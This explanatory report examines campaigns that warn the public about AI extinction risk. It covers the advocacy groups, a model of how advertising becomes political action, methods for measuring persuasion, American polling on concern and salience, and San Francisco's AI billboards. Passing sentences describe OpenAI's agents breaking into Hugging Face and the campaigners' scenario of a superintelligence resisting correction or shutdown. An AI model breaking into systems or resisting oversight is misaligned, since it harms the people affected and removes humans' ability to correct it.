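# Campaigns to warn the public about AI extinction risk: what advertising and in-person outreach can achieve outside the tech hubs

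## What are these campaigns, and how is their success measured?

AI extinction risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. Campaigns about it try to convince ordinary people that this could happen and to move them to do something about it. Campaign groups buy billboards and television time, sponsor online videos, publish books, hold workshops in public libraries and march past company offices. The campaigns began in about 2023, the first full year after the chatbot ChatGPT appeared, and grew much larger in 2025 and 2026.

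### The claim, and who disputes it

The warning is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Companies train modern AI on vast amounts of data rather than programming it line by line. On its campaign site, *Do not accept*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, likens this training to animal breeding. Campaigners reason that a superintelligence trained this way could end up with aims its makers never intended, that it would out-plan anyone who tried to correct it or switch it off, and that humans would not survive the loss of control. They differ in how sure they are. MIRI (2025) restates the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller by its president, Nate Soares, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky: if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods,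 "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Other groups say only that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

The best-known one-sentence version of the warning was published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It declares that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories did not commit to a probability, date or remedy, which helps explain how people building the technology could sign alongside people who want it stopped. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the purpose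 was to "open up discussion". The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, also told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the general public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*.

Experts disagree about the risk. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species, and think the forecasts overestimate existing systems and underestimate the complexity of the real world. The article cites no survey for this claim. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, a figure repeated in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Some of the disagreement is about timing, since a researcher can doubt that the danger is imminent and still think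 the long-run risk deserves attention, which is all the 2023 signatories affirmed. Positions also shift. Meta's leaders did not sign in 2023, but in November 2026 its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned publicly that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. A campaign can raise concern whether or not the concern is justified, so evidence that it persuades people doesn't show which experts are right.

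### From elites to the general public

For about a decade, the people who held this view talked mostly to elites. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on groups that urged universities, think tanks, government and AI laboratories to take the risk seriously. MIRI did technical research from 2000 until about 2022 and only then turned to raising the alarm. In its communications strategy (MIRI, 2024), it still puts policymakers and their staff first, but it also wants to reach the wider public because elected officials want to please their constituents, so regulation becomes more likely as more people call for it.

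The Center for AI Safety made a similar turn in 2025, when it hired the journalist John Sherman to make AI risk a "kitchen-table conversation" (*John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*). In June 2026 it gave its public engagement work to Rochelle Nadhiri, a former communications executive at the brokerage Robinhood (Center for AI Safety, 2026). Transformer's opinion article *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the movement to get what it wants.

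The organisations that recur in the evidence ask for different things.

- MIRI wants an urgent international pause on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. MIRI asks supporters to write to their representatives and to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others pledge too.
- PauseAI, a protest and volunteer group, also wants a global halt, by treaty, until developers can work safely and under democratic control, as it explains in PauseAI's *Theory of Change*. PauseAI (2024) drew the line at systems more powerful than GPT-4, a model of 2023 that the industry has long since overtaken.
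- ControlAI, based in Britain, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence outright, and in ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* it gives supporters tools for contacting lawmakers.
- The Future of Life Institute gathered hundreds of prominent signatures in 2025 for a prohibition of superintelligence. Its $8 million advertising campaign of 2026, which Combs (2026) describes in *'Protect what's human'*, asks viewers for something milder, to "regulate AI".
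- The Center for AI Safety states its aim broadly, as reducing societal-scale risks from AI through research and advocacy.
- The AI Safety Awareness Project runs free workshops for a mainstream audience in American cities. It wants people to form a view and voice it: the slides of AI Safety Awareness Project's *Where is AI in 2026 and Where is it Going?* (2026) put this as "Knowledge → Opinion → Voice".
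- The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans, describes its purpose in Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) as making "responsible AI a human priority", and it advises campaigners to talk about everyday harms.

The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI and the Seismic Foundation all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), together with trade unions and religious bodies. The declaration, as reproduced in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, would prohibit superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it is safe.

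The differences matter when measuring success. A parent who signs a petition because an advertisement made her worry about her children's friendships has helped the Future of Life Institute, but her signature is no evidence that she has heard of extinction risk, let alone believes in it.

### The steps between an advertisement and a law

People can drop out at several points between seeing a billboard and influencing a vote in a legislature. The table follows an imaginary campaign through these points, using invented figures. A group spends $200,000 on video advertising in a mid-sized American state. At $20 per thousand impressions, where an impression is one showing to one person, that buys 10 million impressions. Each viewer sees the advertisement five times on average, so its reach, the number of different people who see it, is 2 million.

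| Step | What it takes to pass | Share who pass | People left | Cost per person left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The advertisement appears in front of the person | – | 2,000,000 | $0.10 |
| Attention | The person watches enough to take it in | 25% | 500,000 | $0.40 |
| Awareness | The person can now say what the risk is, and could not before | 20% | 100,000 | $2 |
| Concern | The person rates the risk as likelier or worse when asked | 10% | 10,000 | $20 |
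| Salience | AI now ranks, unprompted, among the things the person votes on | 10% | 1,000 | $200 |
| Mobilisation | The person writes to a representative | 10% | 100 | $2,000 |

None of these rates looks disastrous by itself, but together they reduce 2 million viewers to 100 letters. Spread over eight congressional districts, that is about a dozen letters per office, and those letters must still influence policy. Errors in the rates also multiply. If the true rate at each of the five steps is a third lower than in the table, the campaign produces 13 letters.

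Real campaigns are less orderly than this table. Someone who was already worried can see a link and write a letter the same evening, skipping the stages in the middle. One viewer may persuade their whole family. Press coverage reaches people the campaign didn't pay to reach. The rates also depend on one another, since a shocking film may hold more attention but be less convincing.

The easiest measures to confuse are concern, which is whether people see AI as a threat, and salience, which is how important they think the issue is compared with others. In the autumn of 2026 the pollster David Shor, quoted by thezvi in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, found that 64% of American voters thought AI could well threaten humanity's survival, but that AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) explains why the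 ranking matters. Drawing on earlier political research, it argues that elites and institutions determine the outcome when the public does not much care about an issue, and that this currently favours the technology lobby in the United States.

Campaigners disagree about the step at which they lose the most people. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, speaks of a "massive awareness gap", which calls for explaining the risk to as many people as possible. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* starts from the view that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but still need to treat it as a top priority. If that is right, teaching another million people what superintelligence is will change little.

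The same disagreement arose in November 2026 over the film MIRI made for *Do not accept*. In *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, rcc (2026) objected that the film never explains what superintelligence is or why it would kill anyone, so a newcomer could watch it all and learn only that extinction is bad. In the table's terms, the film would get that viewer's attention but not create awareness. Another user, Caleb Biddulph, replied that plenty of people already know the idea and distrust AI companies, so a film needs to give them only a reason to sign.

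ControlAI's figures are the closest real equivalent to the table. The group says it informs millions of people, helps tens of thousands contact their representatives, and briefs hundreds of policymakers. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, gives figures for the last steps in Britain. ControlAI's mailing list has more than 200,000 names, about a quarter of them British. The British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails, and the post estimates that those emails alone led roughly 5 to 10 parliamentarians to sign the campaign's statement, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

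ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* counts more than 110 supporters among British lawmakers, so by this estimate the emails account for fewer than one in ten. Direct briefings probably persuaded most of the others. The estimate is uncertain because nobody knows which members would have signed anyway, and the emails may have made some members more willing to accept a briefing.

### How to tell whether a campaign worked

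The easiest evidence to collect is the platform's own data on views and clicks. This data measures exposure and, where the platform records how long people watched, some aspects of attention, but it doesn't measure belief. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that one of them flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in its title, after which it drew 10 million views. That figure doesn't show whether the video persuaded anyone.

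Self-selection also biases measures such as clicks, because people who choose to click, attend or stay to the end already differ from those who do not. AI Safety Awareness Project's *AI Safety Week O'ahu Events* (2026) advertised a free session on AI for older people in a Hawaiian public library, at one o'clock on a Monday. Anyone who came had a free afternoon and some curiosity about AI, so their opinions at the end of the session could not represent those of the island's residents.

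Signatures and letters are harder to dismiss than views because they require people to act, but they too may come from people who were worried long before the campaign reached them. Trippenbach and colleagues looked instead at online searches and found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 statement and the events that followed it. People are unlikely to search for something just to please a researcher, which is an advantage of search data. But frightened people may never search for that phrase, and national search trends can't show the effect of any one campaign.

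In 2024, MIRI said the effects of op-eds, podcasts and interviews were hard to measure, so it tried all of them. A year later, it said it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence, though its staff had the impression that strangers had become more aware of the issue. It also wanted to hire someone to find out which kinds of communication work.

Researchers can get closer to measuring belief by surveying people before and after an advertising campaign or talk, asking each time how likely they think extinction is. But other events between the surveys can also change people's answers. After OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face and the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning, Shor reported that the salience of AI had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. Any billboard campaign surveyed before and after that week would have looked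 very successful. Researchers can address this by also surveying a comparison group that never saw the billboards, provided that it resembles the group that did.

People's answers can also change without their beliefs changing, because they guess what the researcher or speaker hopes to hear. This is called a demand effect. Wilson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a pilot experiment in which people spent an average of about three minutes with educational material about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, 79% reported that they had become more concerned, and 80% that they had become more supportive of federal regulation. Some of that change may well be real, but anyone asked whether they are more concerned right after reading about catastrophe can tell which answer would please the researcher. People are also poor judges of how much their own views have changed. Researchers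 get a more trustworthy figure when they ask for the same rating before and after, without mentioning change, or when they ask the question days later in a seemingly unrelated survey.

Survey experiments control for both self-selection and the news. The researcher randomly assigns people to read either the message or something unrelated, then asks everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, and both are exposed to the same headlines, so any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce comes from the message. This difference is called the persuasion effect. The design works well for comparing different wordings. It is less informative about advertising in ordinary life, because participants have already agreed to read what they are given. They start at the third row of the table, so the experiment leaves out the large losses in the first two rows.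 Demand effects can also survive randomisation, since only one group sees the message that reveals the study's purpose.

Most such studies question people within minutes, when the effect is largest. The effect then decays over the following days or months. If a film raised concern by 10 points on the day and the gain halved every two weeks, about 2.5 points would remain after a month, and almost nothing by an election six months away. Only a second survey of the same people can establish the true rate of decay, and some of them will not answer it. Campaigns have a practical reason to ask people to act at once, because a letter sent on the evening of the film remains sent even if the writer's concern later fades.

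A field experiment tests a campaign under ordinary conditions by randomly assigning who receives it. A campaign might take a list of 50,000 households, randomly choose half for a visit from a canvasser, and later survey both halves. Or it might pair similar towns and toss a coin to decide which town in each pair gets billboards. The result includes everyone assigned to the campaign, even people who never opened the door or noticed a billboard, so it accounts for missed contacts and inattention, which a survey experiment does not. This is the best method for measuring what a campaign achieves in a place.

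A modest campaign can work exactly as planned and still have an effect too small for a survey of ordinary size to detect. In the imaginary campaign, 10,000 of the 2 million people reached became more concerned, which is half a percentage point. Suppose that about half the state's residents called themselves concerned beforehand, and that all 10,000 went from unconcerned to concerned. To have an 80% chance of detecting that shift by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 157,000 interviews in each of the two groups, and the survey would cost more than the advertising. Detecting a shift of five points would take about 1,600 interviews in each group.

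Experiments that compare places have two further difficulties. Neighbours read the same local news and talk to one another, so a thousand interviews in one town provide much less information than a thousand spread over fifty towns, and the number of towns matters more than the number of people. Messages can also reach the comparison towns, through commuters who drive past billboards in the next town or clips that do well online, which makes the campaign look weaker than it was. The more a campaign depends on press coverage and sharing, the harder it is to find people it hasn't reached.

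## What does the public already believe about AI and extinction?

Most Americans tell pollsters they worry AI could threaten human survival, but few count AI among the issues that matter most to them. Almost all of the best evidence is American, and much of it dates from September 2026, when the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic were still in the news.

### How many people are worried

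Four polls from 2026 asked directly about human survival, and their headline figures range from 27% to 73%. The highest is the share of adults who said they were very or somewhat concerned in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That poll surveyed 1,202 people, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. Two weeks earlier, a poll by the research firm Public First for Politico found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). In the spring, before the summer's incidents, YouGov (2026) found 45% concerned that AI would end the human race. The lowest figure, 27%, is the share of registered voters who think extinction is likely, from a poll for the magazine The Argument reported in Jain's *25% of voters think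 AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

| Poll | Question | Sample and dates | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 1,202 US adults, 24–27 September 2026 | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| Politico and Public First, from The Blaze | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 2,064 US adults, online, 13–15 September 2026 | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
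| Jain | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 3,008 US registered voters, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 27% likely |
| YouGov | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth? | 1,099 US adult citizens, online, 31 March–2 April 2026 | 18% very, 27% somewhat |

(The questions are paraphrased.)

People can worry about something they think unlikely, as a homeowner might about fire, so a campaign would be wrong to quote the 73% as the share of Americans who expect AI to kill everyone. News reports also combine different answers. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) summarises the Politico poll as two-thirds warning of "moderate risk", when only 26% chose that answer and 37% chose something worse.

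The newest poll from outside the United States is Russian. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,800 adults from 3 to 6 November. Fears of AI escaping human control were definitely or probably justified according to 59% of respondents, while 31% called them exaggerated. The question was about loss of control, which a person can fear without expecting anyone to die.

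### Why the answers differ so much

Quinnipiac and YouGov both asked people how concerned they were, but their results differed by 28 points. Part of the gap comes from people who had no opinion. YouGov offered "not sure" as an option and 18% chose it, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Leaving those people out of both polls raises YouGov's figure to 54% and Quinnipiac's to about 74%, which leaves a 20-point gap. Wording probably explains some of it, since it is easier to be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it "will cause the end" of the human race. Six months of news between the two polls may also have contributed. Nobody can say how much each factor mattered, because no pollster asked both questions in the same week.

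Polls on the pace of development have the same problem. YouGov (2026) found in May 2026 that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports the lower figure from a September poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The difference is more likely to come from how the two organisations recruit their samples and which answers they offer than from Americans growing calmer over a summer in which AI agents attacked a company. YouGov's published shares for "too fast", "about right" and "too slow" add up to 100%, so they include no undecided respondents.

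It is therefore safest to judge trends from a single question asked the same way each time. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-running, comparable opinion data on AI is rare. One good series comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the latest results, from 3,488 adults surveyed in June.

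| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Aged 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Aged 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |

Concern jumped in 2023, and the national figure has barely moved since, while extinction campaigns grew from almost nothing over those three years. This doesn't prove the campaigns had no effect, because the survey question was about AI in daily life and was asked before the events of September. The flat national figure also includes opposite changes by age. Adults under 30 became much more worried after 2024, while people aged 50 to 64 became less worried.

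Results from other repeated poll questions are mixed. YouGov (2025) found that concern about AI ending the human race had risen since March of that year. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, in polling by Bentley University and Gallup. But when Quinnipiac asked in March and September 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, the answers hardly changed, with 53% expecting more harm in September. The summer's incidents may have made people more alarmed about the far-off danger without changing what they expect from the AI they encounter at work or on their phones.

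A forum post cites the Seismic Foundation for a much larger change, a fall in concern about loss of control from 67% to 36% in two years. Neither the Pew series nor YouGov's extinction question shows a similar drop. Unless both percentages come from asking comparable people the same question, a change in the question is a more likely explanation than a change in opinion.

### What people want done

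Support for regulation is broad and doesn't depend much on how the question is worded. In YouGov's spring poll, 75% of respondents wanted AI more regulated (48% "much more" and 27% "somewhat more"). Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, a more demanding test because the question includes a drawback. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports for AP-NORC that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many want it to prioritise protecting workers.

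Support for stopping AI is harder to measure because it depends on the alternatives offered. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. The results are consistent if many people who choose a pause over continuing would prefer a milder option when offered one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 adults surveyed from 16 to 18 September, likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

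The typical American is therefore closer to the Future of Life Institute's advertising slogan, "regulate AI", than to the halt that MIRI and PauseAI want. Still, 30% of American adults is about 80 million people. None of these questions covered a ban on superintelligence alone, which ControlAI wants, and a person could favour such a ban while wanting ordinary AI to continue.

People can want AI to be "much more regulated" without accepting the extinction argument, since they may be worried about criminals using chatbots rather than about superintelligence. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Campaigners' central claim is about AI that acts against its makers' wishes, so just over half of respondents were more worried about a somewhat different danger.

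### Are people outside the tech hubs less worried?

YouGov's spring poll is the most useful here because its published tables break down general attitudes to AI by region.

| | Northeast | Midwest | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel concerned about advances in AI | 45% | 50% | 47% | 46% |
| Feel excited about them | 13% | 13% | 15% | 22% |
| Expect AI to be bad for society | 38% | 50% | 44% | 46% |
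| Expect AI to be good for their own lives | 25% | 26% | 29% | 40% |

Concern is nearly the same in every region, but people in the West are more optimistic, especially about their own lives. Each regional figure could be off by 6 to 9 points by chance, so most of the differences in the table mean little. But the 14-point gap between the West and the Midwest in the last row is probably real.

The West is a poor stand-in for the tech hubs, since it includes Wyoming and New Mexico as well as San Francisco. An ordinary national poll includes too few people from the Bay Area to measure their views separately. The area has a little over 2% of the American population, which would be about 25 people in a sample of 1,099, and a percentage based on 25 people can be wrong by 20 points either way. To compare the Bay Area with small towns reliably, a pollster would have to interview several hundred extra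 people from each group.

Another rough comparison is between people who have worked in technology and Americans overall. In a separate survey, YouGov asked about the chance that "a technology" would end the human race, without mentioning AI. Of all Americans, 41% were concerned and 45% were not. Of those who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned and 51% were not. Tech workers were about as worried as everyone else, and the main difference was that fewer of them had no opinion.

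Education shows a similar pattern. In YouGov's spring poll, 48% of people without a college degree were concerned about AI, against 45% of graduates. But 42% of graduates expected AI to be good for society, against 25% of non-graduates, and non-graduates were twice as likely to be unsure how AI would affect their own lives (15% against 7%). Fear of losing work to technology has also spread among both groups. According to RTTNews' *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* (2026), Gallup found in August that 25% of graduate workers and 29% of other workers feared that technology would soon make their jobs obsolete.

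Party matters more, though how much depends on whether pollsters ask if people are concerned or how strongly they feel. Bangor Daily News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that the AP-NORC poll found worries in both parties, and in a May YouGov poll Democrats were only nine points more likely than Republicans to say AI was moving too fast. In the Politico poll, 72% of 2024 Democratic voters and 61% of 2024 Republican voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. The gap is much wider for the strongest answers. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 29% of Republicans. Because small-town America votes heavily Republican, a campaign there may find many people who agree that AI is risky but fewer who feel strongly about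 it.

On this evidence, people far from the industry are about as concerned as people near it, less enthusiastic about AI and more often undecided. It is unclear whether they know less about extinction risk in particular. These polls don't test what people know, and YouGov's tables don't separate heavy users of AI from the 26% of Americans who never use it.

### Is awareness, concern or salience in short supply?

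Asking people about AI and human survival introduces the idea to anyone who had never thought of it, a problem that an open question avoids. In 2024 the research group Rethink Priorities asked British adults to name likely causes of human extinction in their own words, and about 9% named AI. That figure predates the events of 2026, and no newer poll appears to have repeated the question.

The difference between the 9% and Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't measure the awareness gap, because the two polls were in different countries and two years apart. People also answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, so someone who had heard of AI risk but thought of nuclear war would count among the other 91%. The result does show that in 2024 AI wasn't the disaster most British people thought of first.

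In YouGov's spring poll, 54% said that AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so, which is one premise of the extinction argument. Another 19% weren't sure. None of the pollsters asked whether people could explain why a more intelligent machine might be hard to control, so nobody knows how many Americans could say what the risk is.

Salience is better measured, and it is low. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. By subtraction, about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and made AI a top issue. The other 4% who ranked AI highly did not think extinction likely, and presumably had more immediate concerns, such as jobs or children. Jain's title goes too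 far in claiming that the quarter "don't care", since people can care a great deal about an issue outside their top two.

That poll came before the summer's incidents, but later ones don't show AI near the top either. In the autumn, David Shor ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026), published by Gallup days before the November midterms, reported that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities. Open-ended questions give a similar order, although the best example is older. Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked people in 107 countries to name their nation's most important problem. Newsbomb's *Παγκόσμιος «πονοκέφαλος» το οικονομικό άγχος* (2026) reports that an average of 23% named the economy, with work, politics and safety next. In the United States, about a third named politics and government, according to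 WTOP News' *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026).

By contrast, ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli account of the midterms, reports that AI and data centres were a decisive or central factor for 56% of voters. It attributes the figure to exit polls but doesn't name a pollster. Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence of what voters believe about extinction, because it combines AI with local disputes over data centres.

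Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical while voters can't see it in their own lives, which could explain why someone who expects catastrophe would worry more about prices. YouGov's spring poll supports this. In it, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot. Views on jobs show the same gap. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over ten years, while only 27% of workers feared that technology would soon make their own jobs obsolete.

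Surveys also find that people worry more about other dangers of AI than about extinction. YouGov's respondents were far more likely to be "very concerned" about deepfakes (63%), lost privacy (54%), less face-to-face contact (47%) or the replacement of jobs (45%) than about the end of the human race (18%). The Seismic Foundation, which surveyed over 10,000 people in five countries, also found more concern about jobs and relationships than about existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues used survey data from five countries to divide the public into audience groups, and identified two, "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians", as the most promising to mobilise. Analysts base such groups on patterns in survey answers, and a different analyst could group people differently. A campaign aimed at urbanites who like technology might also end up in the places where the industry is already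 based.

More Americans worry about AI than treat it as a voting issue. If a campaign in an Ohio town raised the share of residents who call AI a threat from 65% to 70%, it would add to concern that was already widespread. Campaigners would learn more by asking residents, before and after the campaign, to name the issues that will decide their vote. Only 2% of registered voters already connect extinction with their vote, but that is more than three million people, many times the number on ControlAI's mailing list.

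## Why might a campaign centred on San Francisco miss most people?

Roughly one American in 400 lives in San Francisco, yet several groups have bought billboards there to warn about AI. Residents see those warnings among hundreds of advertisements for AI products. Almost everyone else sees them only if somebody shares a photograph or a journalist writes about them.

### The city's billboards

In March 2026, San Francisco Chronicle reporters cycled around the city to record its billboards, because a legal settlement had sealed the details of the city government's own list. They found 489, excluding street-level advertising such as pavement screens. Nearly half advertised "AI-native" companies, meaning those whose websites describe AI as the core of their product, according to World Journal's *AI廣告大看板遍布舊金山*, a Chinese-language account of the survey. Il Foglio's *Three billboards outside San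 Francisco, California* (2026) gives a figure of 1,500 spaces, perhaps because it includes smaller sites.

San Francisco voters banned new billboards in March 2002, and under the San Francisco Planning Department's rules, a general advertising sign must have stood legally before the ban took effect. Prices have risen because supply is fixed and AI companies have plenty of money. According to invidis (2026), the most prominent sites on US 101, the highway from the airport into the city, can cost $200,000 to $250,000 a month. AdQuick, which sells outdoor advertising, lists a more typical price of $15,000 to $60,000 or more for four weeks at a flagship site on that road.

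AI companies buy billboards partly for prestige. The marketing consultant Michelle Garrett told NPR that billboards make startups look big and successful, in a story Michigan Public carried as *Do you understand this billboard?* (2026). Many slogans make sense only to engineers. Baseten, which sells AI infrastructure, used "Own Your SLAs", and its head of marketing accepted that the company's advertisements mean nothing to a lot of people.

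San Francisco's AI billboards hardly mention safety. Fast Company's *What San Francisco's AI billboards say about the state of the industry* (2026) describes them as "sidestepping safety, job loss, and anyone outside the bubble". The claim about job loss is too strong, because KQED (2026), the local public broadcaster, found many billboards on which companies promised that AI would help workers rather than replace them.

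Those companies were answering Artisan, a San Francisco startup that sells an AI sales agent. In late 2024 it put up posters that read "Stop Hiring Humans" and "Artisans Won't Complain About Work-Life Balance". Its chief executive, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, admitted that they were ragebait, meant to publicise the company by provoking angry posts. Carmichael-Jack (2026), in *Why we put "stop hiring humans" on billboards*, argues that the slogan referred only to tedious work such as mass emailing. Artisan retired the slogan in August 2026 and announced that it was hiring its first human business development representative.

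### Warnings among the advertisements

MIRI planned a billboard in San Francisco, and posters in the subways of Washington or New York, for the September 2025 launch of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It invited the public to submit designs, and some commenters worried that passers-by would mistake the entries for film or game posters. The title uses ordinary words, unlike most neighbouring slogans, but a driver who has never heard of superintelligence can't tell what "it" is.

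Replacement.AI, an anonymous satire, posed as an AI company that was open about its contempt for people. Its billboard on Market Street advertised an AI that does your daughter's homework, reads her bedtime stories, "romances her" and "deepfakes her". The address on the billboard led to a mock corporate website and eventually to a form for writing to representatives about unsafe AI development. Gazetteer SF's *So funny we forgot to laugh* could not establish who paid for the campaign. Broke-Ass Stuart (2025), a local news site, reports that the makers used a language model to help people write the letters.

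Abby Connect, a Las Vegas receptionist service, ran a campaign in San Francisco from October 2025 to January 2026 that at first looked like a warning about extinction. The first ads read "Humanity had a good run" in white letters on black, above the address of a website with an anonymous essay about AI. The next posters advertised Nurture OS, a fake app that would let parents hand their parenting to AI. Finally the company, which also sells an AI receptionist, revealed its name and its slogan, "Stop Firing Humans". Las Vegas Review-Journal's *This Las Vegas company launched an anti-AI campaign in San Francisco* puts the cost in the hundred-thousand-dollar range, for about five billboards and 30 to 40 bus shelters at any one time.

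Some viewers took the satires for real advertisements. A Reddit user posted the Replacement.AI billboard believing it was real, and Gazetteer SF describes a long argument in the comments about why nobody had spotted the joke. Hoodline (2025) reports that many people online made the same mistake until others pointed out how exaggerated the text was. Abby Connect's chief executive, Nathan Strum, saw people discuss Nurture OS as a genuine product, although its website's footer read "If You Want This App, You're A Bad Parent". No one has counted how many people were fooled. The confusion is understandable, because a real company had recently advertised "Stop Hiring Humans" in the same city.

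People may mistake sincere warnings for advertising, because companies have started to use fear of AI to sell things. Il Foglio reports that in July 2026 the software company Notion covered San Francisco with posters that carried only the words "AI Dread?" and a telephone number that played messages of support. Anyone who has looked into the slogan "Humanity had a good run" and found that it advertised a receptionist service has good reason to expect the next poster about the end of the world to be an advertisement too.

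### How many people see a billboard

Companies that sell billboard space estimate a sign's audience from the number of people who pass it, using traffic counts or location data from mobile phones. They then reduce that number according to the sign's size, angle, lighting and distance, which affect how likely a passer-by is to notice it. The result is a number of impressions. To convert impressions into reach, the number of different people, they also need phone data or travel surveys that show how often the same people pass, though neither figure shows whether anyone read the words.

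Repeat journeys account for many of a billboard's views on a commuter road. The figures below are an invented example for one billboard over four weeks. A commuter who drives past twice each working day sees it 40 times.

| | People | Times each passes | Impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular commuters | 40,000 | 40 | 1,600,000 |
| Occasional travellers | 200,000 | 2 | 400,000 |
| Total | 240,000 | 8.3 on average | 2,000,000 |

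The advertiser pays for 2 million impressions but reaches 240,000 people, and a sixth of those people account for 80% of the impressions. Renting nine more billboards along the same road would bring the total to about 20 million impressions but reach few new people. Repetition has some value, since a driver may need several passes to take in an unfamiliar idea, but the fortieth pass probably adds very little.

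A campaign centred on San Francisco can also directly reach only a small share of Americans. *Billboards in San Francisco*, a guide for advertisers from BillboardsIn, puts the city's population at about 800,000 and the Bay Area's at more than 7 million, or about 0.2% and a little over 2% of roughly 340 million Americans. Changing the minds of everyone in the Bay Area would move a national poll by about two points. Most of San Francisco also lies within one of the country's 435 congressional districts, so letters from its residents go mainly to one office in the House of Representatives.

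The city's prices make the comparison worse. One month on the most expensive billboard costs $250,000. At $20 per thousand impressions, the rate in the imaginary video campaign described earlier, the same money would show a video five times to each of 2.5 million people, about three times the population of San Francisco.

### From the street to the internet

A billboard can reach far more people if passers-by photograph it. The picture spreads on social media, journalists notice the argument about it, and their articles reach people who have never visited the city. Replacement.AI's billboard spread this way. The influencer Matt Bernstein shared a photograph, people discussed it in long threads, and the technology site Futurism ran Landymore's *Bystanders Horrified by Slightly-Too-Honest AI Billboard*.

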